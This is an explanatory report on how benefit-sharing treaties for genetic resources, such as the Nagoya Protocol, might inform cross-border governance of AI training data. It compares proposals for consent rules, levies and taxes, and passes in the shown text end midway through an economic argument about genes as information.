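# What benefit-sharing treaties for genetic resources suggest about cross-border governance of AI training data

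## What do benefit-sharing treaties require, and which AI data are in question?

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) rules require users to get permission to use a resource and to share the gains with its provider. Governments first wrote such rules for plants, animals and microbes. The provider is the country or community the resource comes from, and the user is the researcher or company that works with it. The founding treaty is the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect at the end of 1993. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set out procedures for carrying out the Convention's general promises. Some scholars, campaigners and governments now want similar rules for the text, images and speech used to train AI models, much of which crosses borders without anyone asking permission in the country it came from.

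### Why the Convention gave states control

Before 1992, law and custom mostly treated wild plants and crop varieties as a common heritage of humankind. A botanist could carry seeds home, and a company could patent what it made from them. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* (2026) describes the resulting complaint that the free flow of genetic material widened the gap between countries with a strong industrial base and poorer countries rich in species, which supplied raw material and bought back expensive products. Critics call it biopiracy when a company takes biological material, or a community's knowledge of it, without permission or payment.

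The Madagascar periwinkle is a well-known example. In the 1950s the US drug company Eli Lilly tested the plant, and compounds from it became two cancer drugs, vincristine and vinblastine. Synapse (2019), a student newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco, puts Lilly's revenue from them at over one billion dollars and notes that Indigenous people in Madagascar had long used the plant against diabetes. DW's *Traditional medicine* (2013) reported that people who have long used such plants generally get nothing from the companies' sales.

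It is hard to say, though, whom Lilly should have paid, or for what. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, Gordon Svoboda put the periwinkle on Lilly's test list because he remembered reports that people in the Philippines had used it for diabetes. Synapse reports that Lilly also drew on the findings of healers in Jamaica. So the lead did not come from the plant's country of origin, and the traditional use was for a different disease from the one the drugs treat.

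The Convention's preamble, reproduced on the UN treaty portal InforMEA, reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. It describes only conservation as a "common concern of humankind", so states share the duty to protect species while control over them remains national. Strobeyko reads this as a continuation of decolonisation, when newly independent states claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.

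Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity sets the rules for access to genetic resources and for sharing the benefits. A genetic resource is plant, animal, microbial or other biological material of actual or potential value that contains functional units of heredity, which in practice means almost anything with DNA in it. National governments decide who may have access (15.1). Access requires the prior informed consent of the providing country, unless that country decides otherwise (15.5), and must be on mutually agreed terms (15.4). Each member must also adopt measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial benefits fairly with the providing country (15.7). But members must also try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses (15.2).

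These rules take effect only through national laws, which the Convention obliges its 196 members to pass. *Ethical, legal, and social issues in the Earth BioGenome Project* (Sherkow, Barker and colleagues, 2022) points out that enforcement of those laws has been inconsistent. A permit law is also much harder to enforce once the sample has left the country. The Nagoya Protocol exists largely to fix this second problem, by giving duties to the countries where the research happens.

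### One plant sample under the Nagoya Protocol

Suppose a German laboratory wants to test leaves from a plant that grows in Kerala, in southern India, for compounds that kill bacteria. India and Germany are both parties to the Protocol, whose text the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Nagoya Protocol* (2025). Article 2 defines "utilization" as research and development on the material's genetic or biochemical composition, so the Protocol covers the project. It would not cover an importer who sold the same leaves as tea.

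The laboratory starts with the ABS Clearing-House, a public website that Article 14 set up, where each country is supposed to post its rules and name the authority that decides. In India that is the National Biodiversity Authority. The laboratory applies and explains what it wants to do. If the authority agrees, it gives prior informed consent, which means it permits access in advance, knowing what the resource will be used for (Article 6.1). Where an Indigenous or local community has an established right over the plant, the country must also take measures to obtain that community's consent or approval (Article 6.2). Article 7 covers traditional knowledge, meaning knowledge, practices and innovations that Indigenous peoples and local communities have developed and hold. If the laboratory wants to use what local healers know about the plant, this article calls for the healers' community to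 consent and to agree terms.

The parties then agree on a contract. Its mutually agreed terms set the conditions of use and the benefits owed, and Article 6.3(g) requires them to be in writing. They may cover patents and what happens if the laboratory passes the sample to someone else or an academic project turns commercial. The benefits can be money, such as a fee per sample, a payment when a drug reaches a given stage of testing, or a royalty. They can also be training, joint research or access to technology. The Protocol sets no rates. Article 5 requires sharing to be "fair and equitable" and leaves the parties to work out what that means in each deal.

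India then issues a permit (6.3(e)) and sends a record of it to the Clearing-House. That record becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance (17.2), which serves as evidence abroad that the laboratory had consent and a contract. The certificate gives a unique identifier, the names of the provider and the user, the material covered, and whether the use is commercial, except where any of this is confidential (17.4).

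Real certificates are fairly plain documents. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2015) announced the first, which was based on an Indian permit for a researcher to study the medicinal knowledge of the Siddi community in Gujarat. The University of Kent (2015) reported that the researcher was a doctoral student. Another Indian record, in the ABS Clearing-House's *Internationally Recognized Certificates of Compliance* (2016), covers research between 2016 and 2019 on biological resources from Kerala and two other states. It limits the user to a specified quantity from agreed locations and forbids intellectual property claims based on the material. Parts of the record are confidential, but outsiders can read the conditions.

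Article 15 of the Protocol obliges Germany, as the user's country, to take measures so that laboratories on its territory use only material obtained in line with the provider's law. Article 17 adds checkpoints, offices that collect information about consent, contracts and the source of the material at some stage between research and sale. In the European Union, users file declarations during research and again at the final stage of product development. The checkpoint can then send a notice, called a communiqué, to India and to the Clearing-House.

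The contract sets when the benefit is due, which may be before the work begins, during it, or years later if a drug sells. Article 9 encourages but does not require both sides to spend it on conservation. If the laboratory fails to pay, India mostly has to pursue the matter as an ordinary contract dispute. Article 18 requires member countries to encourage contract clauses on settling such disputes and to ensure that their legal systems offer a way to pursue them. They must also take effective measures, "as appropriate", on recognising and enforcing foreign judgments and arbitration awards.

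Many countries have yet to set up these systems. According to the Convention secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), 74 of the 96 members that had filed a national report by March 2026 required consent for access to their genetic resources, and 21 had decided not to. Of all 142 members at that date, 65 had a checkpoint, but only 33 had one that had received any information from users. The Clearing-House held 6,269 certificates and 371 checkpoint communiqués, or roughly one communiqué for every seventeen certificates. That ratio somewhat overstates the failure, because most permits are for non-commercial work and some checkpoints report by other routes. Even so, provider countries seldom receive official information about what happened to a sample.

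India had issued more than half of the certificates (3,561 of 6,311) by the end of March 2026, according to News On AIR's *India emerge as global leader in issuing IRCCs under Nagoya Protocol* (2026).

Enforcement in user countries is light. According to the secretariat's review, Germany fined users in two cases, while other users supplied the missing papers afterwards. In some other cases, German officials asked the provider country whether its law applied, got no reply, and had to drop the matter.

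### What lies outside the rules

Davis, Neumann and Zimkus list the main exclusions in a guide for natural history collections. The Protocol does not apply to human genetic resources, to material from the high seas or Antarctica, to goods traded as commodities, or to anything acquired before the Convention took effect on 29 December 1993. Lilly's periwinkle would be excluded because it was acquired before that date.

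The exclusion of human material matters for any comparison with AI. Traditional knowledge is the only thing these treaties cover that people create and hold in their heads, and it counts only when it is associated with a genetic resource. A community's remedy for fever may therefore qualify, but its songs, court records and newspapers do not.

Material under a specialised treaty is outside too, as long as the use fits that treaty's purpose (Article 4.4). Davis and colleagues give the example of peas. A breeder who wants peas for food research can get them through the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), but a company that wants to develop a drug from the antibacterial properties of pea seeds cannot. The same seed can therefore fall under different regimes depending on its intended use.

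It is harder to say whether the treaties cover digital sequence information (DSI), the treaty term for genetic data, such as DNA sequences, held in databases apart from the physical sample. Strobeyko reads the Convention and the Protocol as applying only to physical samples. A company that can download a sequence may never need the physical sample or the permit required for it. Some countries have responded by extending their own access laws to sequence data.

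The United States is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity or its Nagoya Protocol. It attends the Convention's meetings as an observer, and the Convention's list *Parties to the Nagoya Protocol* shows no US signature or ratification. Sherkow and colleagues stress that American researchers must still obey Indian law when they collect samples in India or use samples from there. But Article 15 of the Protocol does not require the US government to check what American laboratories do at home. Several of the largest AI developers are American, so a data treaty on the same pattern could also start without requiring the US government to check what they do.

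### Bilateral and multilateral systems

The Kerala example shows a bilateral system, in which one provider and one user negotiate each case. This gives the provider a say over who uses its material and for what. But it requires an identifiable provider, and if the same plant grows in two countries, a company can go to the one that asks for less. A multilateral system replaces separate deals with a common pool or fund and standard terms for all users. It avoids repeated bargaining and works better for material whose origin is shared or unknown, though each country gives up some control over its own contribution. The Nagoya Protocol is bilateral, but Article 10 requires members to consider a global multilateral mechanism for cross-border cases and for cases where nobody can obtain consent.

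| Instrument | Date | System | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1992, in force 1993 | Bilateral | Binding on 196 parties |
| Plant Treaty | 2001, in force 2004 | Multilateral | Binding on its parties |
| Nagoya Protocol | 2010, in force 2014 | Bilateral | Binding on 143 parties |
| WHO Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework | 2011 | Multilateral | Not binding on states; contracts bind companies that sign them |
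| Decision 16/2 of the Convention's members, which set up the Cali Fund | 2024, fund open since February 2025 | Multilateral | Not binding |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted 2025 | Multilateral | Binding in form, not yet in force |

The Cali Fund is the UN fund that companies using DSI are asked to pay into. The WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement (last row) as legally binding, but states cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. They now aim to finish that annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

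### Pretraining data and preference data

Training data is the text, images, speech or other material a model learns from. Two kinds need to be considered separately for benefit-sharing, because they come from different people and enter training at different stages.

The first is pretraining data, most of which developers collect from the web. Suppose a health worker in Madagascar writes a page in Malagasy about the periwinkle and its uses. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, saves the page along with billions of others. The crawler may belong to an AI developer or to an organisation such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its copies for anyone to download. The developer then removes duplicates, spam and pages it considers low in quality, possibly including the Malagasy page. If the developer keeps the page, software cuts its text into tokens, which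 are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Nobody asked the health worker for permission. A website's operator can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, but compliance is largely voluntary, and the operator is often not the person who wrote the page. Developers license some pretraining material from news publishers, image libraries and forums, but they pay whoever holds the archive, who may or may not pass any of the money on to the people who created the material.

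Preference data records which of several model answers people judged better. It comes later and is much smaller in volume. Developers usually first train the base model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, and then collect comparisons. For example, someone asks whether periwinkle tea can replace diabetes medicine, and the model produces two answers. One only tells the person to see a doctor, while the other gives the same warning but takes the healers' experience seriously. An annotator picks one by following the developer's written guidelines, and uses personal judgement where the guidelines don't cover the case.

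The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers the way the annotators would. The main model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. Others have an AI system make the comparisons according to written principles, which shifts the human choice from the annotators to whoever writes the principles. Each method produces an aligned model, one trained further to behave as its developers intend.

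Annotators who supply preference data agree to the work and are paid a wage or a fee per task, often by a contractor rather than the AI developer. Ordinary users also supply preference data when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. They have accepted the terms of service, probably without reading them, and are usually not paid.

In treaty language, the annotator already has something like mutually agreed terms, while the author of the web page has neither given consent nor signed a contract. The annotator's agreement still differs greatly from the Kerala one because it is between a worker and an employer, involves no government or community, and normally provides only a wage, however much revenue the model later generates.

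Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. On that view, the health worker's permission is not enough if the remedy on the page belongs to a community that never agreed to publish it, and one annotator's choice between two answers about healers cannot replace the healers' own choice.

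## Who wants benefit-sharing for AI data, and what do they propose?

Suppose a developer keeps the health worker's page about the periwinkle in its training data. Some scholars and campaigners would require the developer to ask the healers' community first. Others would let it use the page freely but charge it for selling a model trained on billions of such pages. Opponents of benefit-sharing think the developer needs no permission and owes nothing for reading public pages.

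### Asking communities first

*Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026, accepted by *AI & Society*) argues for combining ABS with Indigenous data sovereignty. It draws on the OCAP and CARE principles.

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. According to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, the First Nations Information Governance Centre has long promoted it. Ownership means a community collectively owns information about itself. Control covers every stage, from deciding what to collect to deciding who may use it. Access is the community's right to see data about itself, no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data, which matters for AI because a community with the only copy can refuse a developer without going to court.

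The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting Indigenous knowledge in academic writing. The open-data movement already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. WAMPUM Lab's *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) objects that FAIR promotes reuse without protecting Indigenous sovereignty.

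The OCAP and CARE principles let the community decide, but they lack the Nagoya Protocol's permits, written contracts and checks in the user's country. The Protocol leaves most decisions to states. Under a combined scheme, Madagascar would record the healers' agreement to the use of the periwinkle page, and the developer's home country would check for that agreement.

Loewen-Colón, a Taino AI ethicist, explains the thinking behind this in *How Colonial Law Shaped Modern Data Extraction*, an episode of the podcast Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery. Colonial powers treated inhabited land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, and he argues that technology companies now treat human behaviour as "data nullius". In his view, clicking "agree" on terms that nobody can negotiate is not real consent. He also faults European data protection law for treating data as something like individual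 property, when it may belong to the life of a whole community.

Some communities already act on these principles without a treaty. *IKTRACE* cites the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted material. But such a demand depends on somebody noticing the copy, and deleting the file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

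At the United Nations, the Indian campaign group IT for Change has asked for benefit-sharing similar to that in the Nagoya Protocol. The UN's advisory body on AI consulted the group's director, Anita Gurumurthy, in May 2024. In *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, Gurumurthy and Ashraf (2024) asked for guarantees that recognise the sovereignty of communities whose data is aggregated by companies, and for ways to share the benefits fairly. They also asked for controls on access to the world's public data, to stop companies from taking it freely and then building monopolies on it.

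Indigenous speakers have made similar demands. Spotted Elk, reporting for the news outlet ICT, describes a UN event where panellists from Norway, Canada, Thailand and the Amazon, among other places, called for free, prior and informed consent in AI development. One speaker, Fernando Marani of New York University, said that those who now hold power "are not governments, but the private sector". This complicates any attempt to copy the Nagoya Protocol, which places its duties on governments.

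In *Large Looting Models*, Jim Thomas, a critic of the biotechnology industry, raises the issue of consent for AI models that learn from DNA and protein sequences and then generate new ones. One such model, Evo 2, was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA) from more than 100,000 species. Its developers could take the sequences from public databases, so the communities that first supplied the samples had no chance to refuse.

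In late 2024 the Convention's members agreed that large companies using DSI "should" pay 0.1 percent of their sales or 1 percent of their profits into what became the Cali Fund. They named AI among the industries concerned. Thomas thinks this may be the first UN decision to accept that AI companies should pay for training data, and a good precedent for creative works. Yet he calls the fund "a retrograde step". A company that once had to agree terms with a particular community can now pay into the fund instead, and the community loses its power to check how the data is used, set conditions or refuse.

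Thomas also finds private contracts inadequate. Basecamp Research, a British company, gathers its genetic data largely through direct agreements with communities, parks and environmental agencies, and promises them part of any profit from products. Thomas objects that its payments mostly cover the labour of collecting samples, and that outsiders cannot check which samples led the company's private model to which product. He adds that investors already value the dataset itself, and communities get no share of that value. This last complaint is weaker than it looks, because investors pay for the data in expectation of later profits, and a reliable royalty would eventually give communities a share of those profits. But the communities have to trust Basecamp to trace products back to their samples.

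### India's plan for community rights in data

In September 2019 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed an eight-member committee, led by Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, to propose rules for non-personal data. Non-personal data does not identify anyone. Examples include weather readings and records of taxi trips without the passengers' details. One committee member, Parminder Jeet Singh, came from IT for Change.

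MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) cites the Nagoya Protocol and India's Biological Diversity Act, and draws five principles from laws of this kind: communities have rights over resources associated with them, their consent is necessary for use, they share in the benefits, they take part in governing the resources, and transparent records help to prevent misuse. The committee reasons that if communities have rights over their genetic data, they should also have economic rights over other collective health data, and by extension over data about their social and economic behaviour.

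In one of the report's examples, which is close to AI training, the state government of Manipur, in north-eastern India, could become the trustee for data on the Meitei language. A data trustee is a government body or nonprofit that builds and manages a shared dataset in a community's interest. Manipur would first have to show a new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, that the dataset would serve the public and that enough community bodies were interested. It would then ask the companies and public bodies holding relevant data to hand over specified parts of it. If a company refused, the Authority would decide whether it had to comply.

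Any organisation registered in India could then apply to use the dataset, for a nominal charge. The companies that supplied the data could recover the cost of anonymising and transferring it, but not of collecting it.

Under this plan, the community mainly gets access to data. A company with Meitei recordings might have to supply some of them for the shared dataset, but it would owe Meitei speakers no royalty, and the speakers could not refuse. The report explains how the committee applied four of its five principles but gives no use for the fifth, consent. It adds that community rights may not interfere with a data collector's own use of the data. Individuals could opt out of having their personal data anonymised for reuse, and a community could complain to the regulator about harm through a nonprofit, but neither option gives the community a veto.

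The first draft, in July 2020, required more of companies. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the draft allowed anyone to request data for economic purposes, such as helping a newcomer compete. Companies would have handed over raw data for free, and received a fair price only where they had added significant value by processing it. The committee got more than 1,500 responses. Its December revision limited compulsory sharing to datasets that serve the public good and did not regulate deals between businesses.

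The committee wanted its framework to become a national law, but that has not happened. Panwar and Gaur (2026), in *Decoding Non Personal Data and Its Governance*, still call it a proposed framework. In 2022 the ministry (MeitY) published a different draft policy, which Deccan Herald described as a way to make non-personal data available to researchers and innovators through a new India Data Management Office. In May 2026 a committee of India's top civil servants approved a national framework for data sharing. MeitY's page on this framework, *National Data Governance*, describes rules and platforms for sharing government data, including a platform of datasets for training AI, but does not mention community rights.

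The idea that India should profit from its data has lasted better. In its Economic Survey for 2025-26, the Government of India says it wants the value of domestic data to stay in the country for the benefit of its people. Informist Media reports that the Survey suggests audit requirements for large-scale AI training, and incentives for companies to choose from a menu of ways to contribute. The government also expects developers to run short of text they can scrape. Business Today (2026) quotes the Survey's call for policymakers to remember the "potential value embedded in India's data".

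That is a claim on behalf of the nation, and a Meitei speaker may see little of the proceeds. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, find that Indian policy treats non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource for promoting domestic companies, with an unclear role for data intermediaries and insufficient privacy protections.

### Levies on AI revenue

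A levy avoids the need to find each provider. Developers could use public material without asking, and would pay according to what they earn.

The best-known proposal comes from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral. His March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, proposed that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe pay a share of its revenue, wherever the company is based. Mistral told AFP that it had in mind 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The money would go into a centrally managed European fund for new content and the cultural sector.

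In return, the companies would gain protection from legal liability for training on material accessible online. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes Mensch as saying licensing deals should continue for uses beyond training. Mistral itself would benefit from the liability protection. AFP notes that the French news site Mediapart had accused it a month earlier of training on copyrighted books. Mistral answered that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works have so many copies online that they are difficult to exclude completely.

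ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that many creators dislike the plan because the fund would not pay them individually for their work. Earlier that month, the European Parliament had opposed a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It instead recommended voluntary collective licences in each sector, payment for past use, and a right for creators to keep their work out of training.

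Mensch's levy would also do little for people outside Europe. He justifies it by the use of publicly available online content, which comes from all over the world, but the fund would support European culture. The health worker in Madagascar would give up any claim in European courts and get nothing in return.

An essay at Bot Populi, from the same series as Thomas's, proposes a levy with a much wider set of beneficiaries. Much of the training data comes from sources with no copyright owner seeking payment, such as public domain books, government data, Wikipedia and posts by people who never expected to earn anything. A levy paid out through copyright societies would miss most of these contributors. For this reason, the essay criticises a December 2025 working paper from another Indian government department, which proposes collecting a share of AI revenue but paying only registered rights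 holders.

Companies would pay the Bot Populi levy when they put an AI service on the market. The essay argues that during training nobody yet knows what the model will earn, and that it is difficult to link particular works to the resulting value. The proceeds would support libraries and archives, public broadcasters, open-access publishers, projects like Wikipedia, and publicly funded AI models. Academic research and open-source development would be exempt. The essay proposes sending some of the money across borders to multilateral cultural institutions, but sets neither that share nor the levy's rate. It accepts that copyright licensing may work better for music and film.

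Thomas and this essay disagree about whether the link between a provider and a user is worth keeping. The difficulty of tracing is a good argument against paying a royalty on each work, but a weaker one against letting communities refuse, since they can do so before collection without anyone calculating what their data is worth.

Nick Vincent, who has researched "data dividends" since 2019, would make companies responsible for tracing data. Vincent (2026) proposes a "presumptive commons-rent tax". Rent is roughly what a company earns beyond a normal return, and the commons is the shared stock of material that people have put online or generated by using online services. Tax authorities would presume that a fixed share of the rent from a highly capable model came from the commons. The company could reduce its bill by showing that it obtained its data fairly, for instance under licence.

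If *R* is the annual rent, *s* the presumed share and *e* the fraction of relevant data that the company can account for, the taxable amount in Vincent's worked example is

*R* × *s* × (1 − *e*).

If a company's rent is 10 billion dollars and the presumed share is 50 percent, the tax rate would apply to 5 billion dollars. If the company accounts for half of its data, the rate would apply to 2.5 billion. The 50 percent is a placeholder, and Vincent notes that the same figure appears in Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public stake in AI companies.

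To claim the reduction, a company would list its datasets, prove how it acquired each one, and show how much it used each in training. It would also run experiments that vary the mix of data to see which sources produced the model's abilities. Accredited auditors would review this evidence, tax authorities would set the rules, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes. Vincent prefers a single global fund because the data comes from everywhere, but thinks national or regional funds that pass on part of their revenue are more realistic.

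The evidence will be hard to produce. Vincent concedes that any attribution will be imperfect because a model's abilities also come from computing power and better algorithms, among other sources. Synthetic data, which other models generate, would need its own rule so that companies could not use it to hide where their material came from. The plan also fails if companies capture the auditors.

### The case for leaving public data open

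The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues against this in *AI and Copyright* (2025). It says nobody should need permission to read a web page, whether they read it themselves or use software. Copyright protects how an author expresses something but leaves facts and ideas free to use, and the EFF sees training a model as mostly extracting patterns from many works. Scientists do something similar in text and data mining, when they run software over thousands of papers to find connections that no reader would notice. A rule that made developers pay for this kind of analysis could make scientists pay too.

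In the United States the legal argument rests on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle with authors. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison because a model can produce countless competing works. He thought developers would often need to pay, but ruled for Meta largely because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

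EFF argues on economic grounds that licensing protects companies that are already rich. They can afford the rights to large collections, while a university or a start-up cannot, so a duty meant to restrain big developers could eliminate their competitors. For scale, the Anthropic settlement equals about a ninth of Mistral's valuation at the time of Mensch's article, which was 13.5 billion dollars.

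This objection is strong against individual licences and case-by-case consent, which require a developer to negotiate before it has earned anything. It is weaker against a levy, because a start-up without revenue would owe nothing, and the Bot Populi version exempts research and open models. It partly applies to Vincent's tax, which also depends on earnings, because a large company could more easily afford the licences and experiments that lower the bill. Vincent also acknowledges a broader worry among economists that taxes on AI could slow growth, investment and the spread of the technology.

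Consent rules could also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If a developer had to find the health worker, the healers and the right office in Madagascar before using one page, it would probably drop the page, and its model would be a little worse in Malagasy.

But the copyright argument does not settle Indigenous claims. A remedy that healers have passed down for generations usually has no single author and no copyright, so ordinary law lets anyone copy the idea. Schulz and Loewen-Colón want new rules partly for such knowledge. A ruling that training is fair use decides what copyright owners can demand, but does not address whether a community should have a say over knowledge that copyright never covered.

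### Sharing benefits without tracing data

Another approach is to help poorer countries gain from AI regardless of whose data went into it. Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, take this approach in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). They define benefit-sharing as efforts to widen and speed up global access to AI's economic and social benefits. Governments and companies could share resources such as computing power, give other countries access to AI systems, or pass on some of the money made from AI.

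Their reasons for sharing are economic development, countries' ability to shape their own technological future, and diplomatic goals, including cooperation on AI governance. A country with little online text would qualify as easily as one with a great deal, which is an advantage if the aim is to help the poorest. But nobody acquires a claim to the benefits. A company that shares computing time out of generosity or diplomacy can stop, whereas a provider with a contract can enforce it.

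| Proposal | Who would owe | What, and to whom | Trigger | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS with OCAP and CARE (Schulz and Loewen-Colón) | Developers that use community data | Consent and a share of benefits, to the community | Access to the data, on the ABS model | National authorities, on the ABS model; the community itself where it holds the data |
| Benefit-sharing akin to Nagoya (Gurumurthy and Ashraf) | Companies that aggregate data | Recognition and a fair share, to source communities | Use of the data | Governments, if it follows the Protocol |
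| Direct accountability (Thomas) | AI companies that use genetic data, perhaps creative works too | Compensation and a power to refuse, to provider communities | Use in training | No enforcer named |
| Community data rights (MeitY, 2020) | Companies and public bodies that hold the data | Parts of their datasets, to a trustee acting for the community | A trustee's request | Non-Personal Data Authority |
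| Content levy (Mensch) | All commercial model providers in Europe | 1.0 to 1.5 percent of revenue, to a European cultural fund | Sale or operation of a model in Europe | Not specified; would need European law |
| Deployment levy (Bot Populi) | Commercial AI services | A levy with no set rate, to public knowledge institutions and public AI | Commercial launch | The country or region that adopts it |
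| Commons-rent tax (Vincent) | Companies that profit from highly capable models | Tax on unexplained data dependence, to national or global funds | Earnings from a capable model | Tax authorities, auditors and courts |
| Open use (EFF) | Nobody | Nothing for training that counts as fair use | None | Courts, through existing copyright law |
| Sharing without a data link (Dennis, Manning and colleagues) | Governments and companies that choose to share | Computing power, access or money, to other countries | A policy decision or agreement | Depends on the agreement |

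## Is data enough like a genetic resource for the rules to carry over?

Diplomats wrote the Nagoya Protocol for leaves, seeds and microbes. Its permits and contracts work best when a resource comes from a particular country, someone there can grant or refuse access, and the user cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. To collect a share of the proceeds, someone also has to trace the resource into a product and decide how much of the product's value it accounts for. Web text meets almost none of these conditions, and genetic sequences already cause many of the same problems. Preference data and collections that a community keeps to itself meet more of these conditions.

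### Where data comes from and who provides it

The treaties depend on a resource having a country of origin. That country is easy to identify for the Kerala leaves, because the laboratory collects them in India and the permit records where. Many species live in several countries, but each sample comes from one of them.

The only record of a genetic sequence's origin may be a database entry, and that entry is often missing. In Decision 16/2, the Convention's members conceded that information on geographical origin is "often incomplete or unrepresentative". The same sequence may also occur in species on several continents. In *UN biodiversity Decision 16/2 is unencumbered by economic thinking*, the economist Joseph Henry Vogel (2025) would therefore define origin as the whole habitat of the species that contain the information, wherever the sample came from.

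A web page can have several plausible origins. A health worker from Madagascar might live in Paris, write in French and publish on a server in Virginia, so three countries could claim the page. The origin of preference data is clearer, since a contractor knows where its annotators live. But an annotator's choice in Nairobi may partly reflect guidelines written in San Francisco.

The treaties also depend on an identifiable provider, such as India or a community of healers. A sequence database usually lists the laboratory that submitted the data, and that laboratory may have no connection to the people who first supplied the organism.

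For web text, a platform or publisher is usually the party able to sign a deal. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the material. The other 17 paid intermediaries such as Reddit, which receives 60 million dollars a year from Google for posts its users wrote. Journalists at Le Monde get a quarter of their paper's AI revenue, but they had a union to bargain for them.

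A community-held corpus, such as recordings that a language council keeps on its own server, has a known location and a holder who can sign an agreement, although community members may dispute the holder's right to speak for them. Paid annotators are easy to identify from the contractor's records.

### Why copying matters

A provider can bargain only if it can refuse access. India can deny a permit, stop a box of leaves at the airport, and refuse further samples to a laboratory that breaks its contract. This power is limited because seeds and microbes reproduce, so a laboratory with a living culture doesn't need to come back for more. But someone still has to take the first specimen out of the country, which gives India a chance to stop it.

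In *ABS*, the legal scholar Chidi Oguamanam points out that the Protocol's checkpoints and its rules on cross-border resources assume that something physical moves. But a researcher who has downloaded a sequence can now order the DNA from a commercial laboratory. Unlike Strobeyko, Oguamanam thinks the treaty texts can still be read to cover sequence data.

Oguamanam also describes how research puts community knowledge online. Projects with Indigenous communities commonly set up websites with text, images, audio and maps, which anyone can mine. The researchers may have agreed conditions with the community, but he considers these mostly unenforceable against outsiders.

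Copying data costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Economists call such goods nonrival because one person's use leaves no less for others, so one developer can use the periwinkle page without depleting it for the next. Once Common Crawl has published a copy, thousands of people may have it. The health worker can take the page down and a court can order one company to delete its file, but nobody can retrieve all the copies, let alone what models have already learned from them.

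A consent rule adopted in 2027 would give communities little power over text that developers had already collected. A payment rule could still cover that text, because a government can charge for a sale made today no matter when the seller obtained the data.

Providers have more power over data that does not exist yet. A forum can cut off access to future posts, and annotators can turn down new work. But once annotators have delivered their judgements, the developer can use those judgements in as many models as it likes, unless the contract limits reuse.

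A community that has never published its recordings is in a stronger position, but the recordings will be awkward to sell. A buyer cannot judge data without examining it, and could copy it while doing so. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A visitor can inspect a plant without taking it away, but the community would have to agree terms before showing anyone more than a small extract of its recordings.

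### Vogel's case that genes are information too

Vogel, who teaches at the University of Puerto Rico and has advised Ecuador's delegation at the Convention's meetings, has argued since the early 1990s that genetic resources are themselves information. Once a drug company knows what is in a leaf, for example, it has little use for the leaf itself. If he is right, data and genetic resources are more alike than a reader of the treaties would think, but the treaties are a poor model for either because they price information as if it were a physical good like timber.

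Ruiz Muller, Vogel and colleagues (2019), in *“Access to Genetic Resources and Benefit-Sharing” in the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework*, use a chair to explain the economics. Making one takes wood, labour, machinery and a design. When factories compete, the price of a chair falls towards the cost of making one more, which still covers the wood and the labour. If anyone may copy the design, its price falls towards the cost of one more copy, which is close to zero, so the designer never recovers the cost of creating it. Governments deal with this by granting temporary monopolies, such as patents and copyright.

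Suppose a frog with a useful gene lives in five countries. Handing a company one frog costs almost nothing, but keeping the frog's forest standing is expensive because each country gives up income from farms or timber. If the countries bargain separately, each expects the others to undercut it, and the price falls to little more than the cost of handing over a frog. They lose the rent, which is the part of the price that perfect competition removes.

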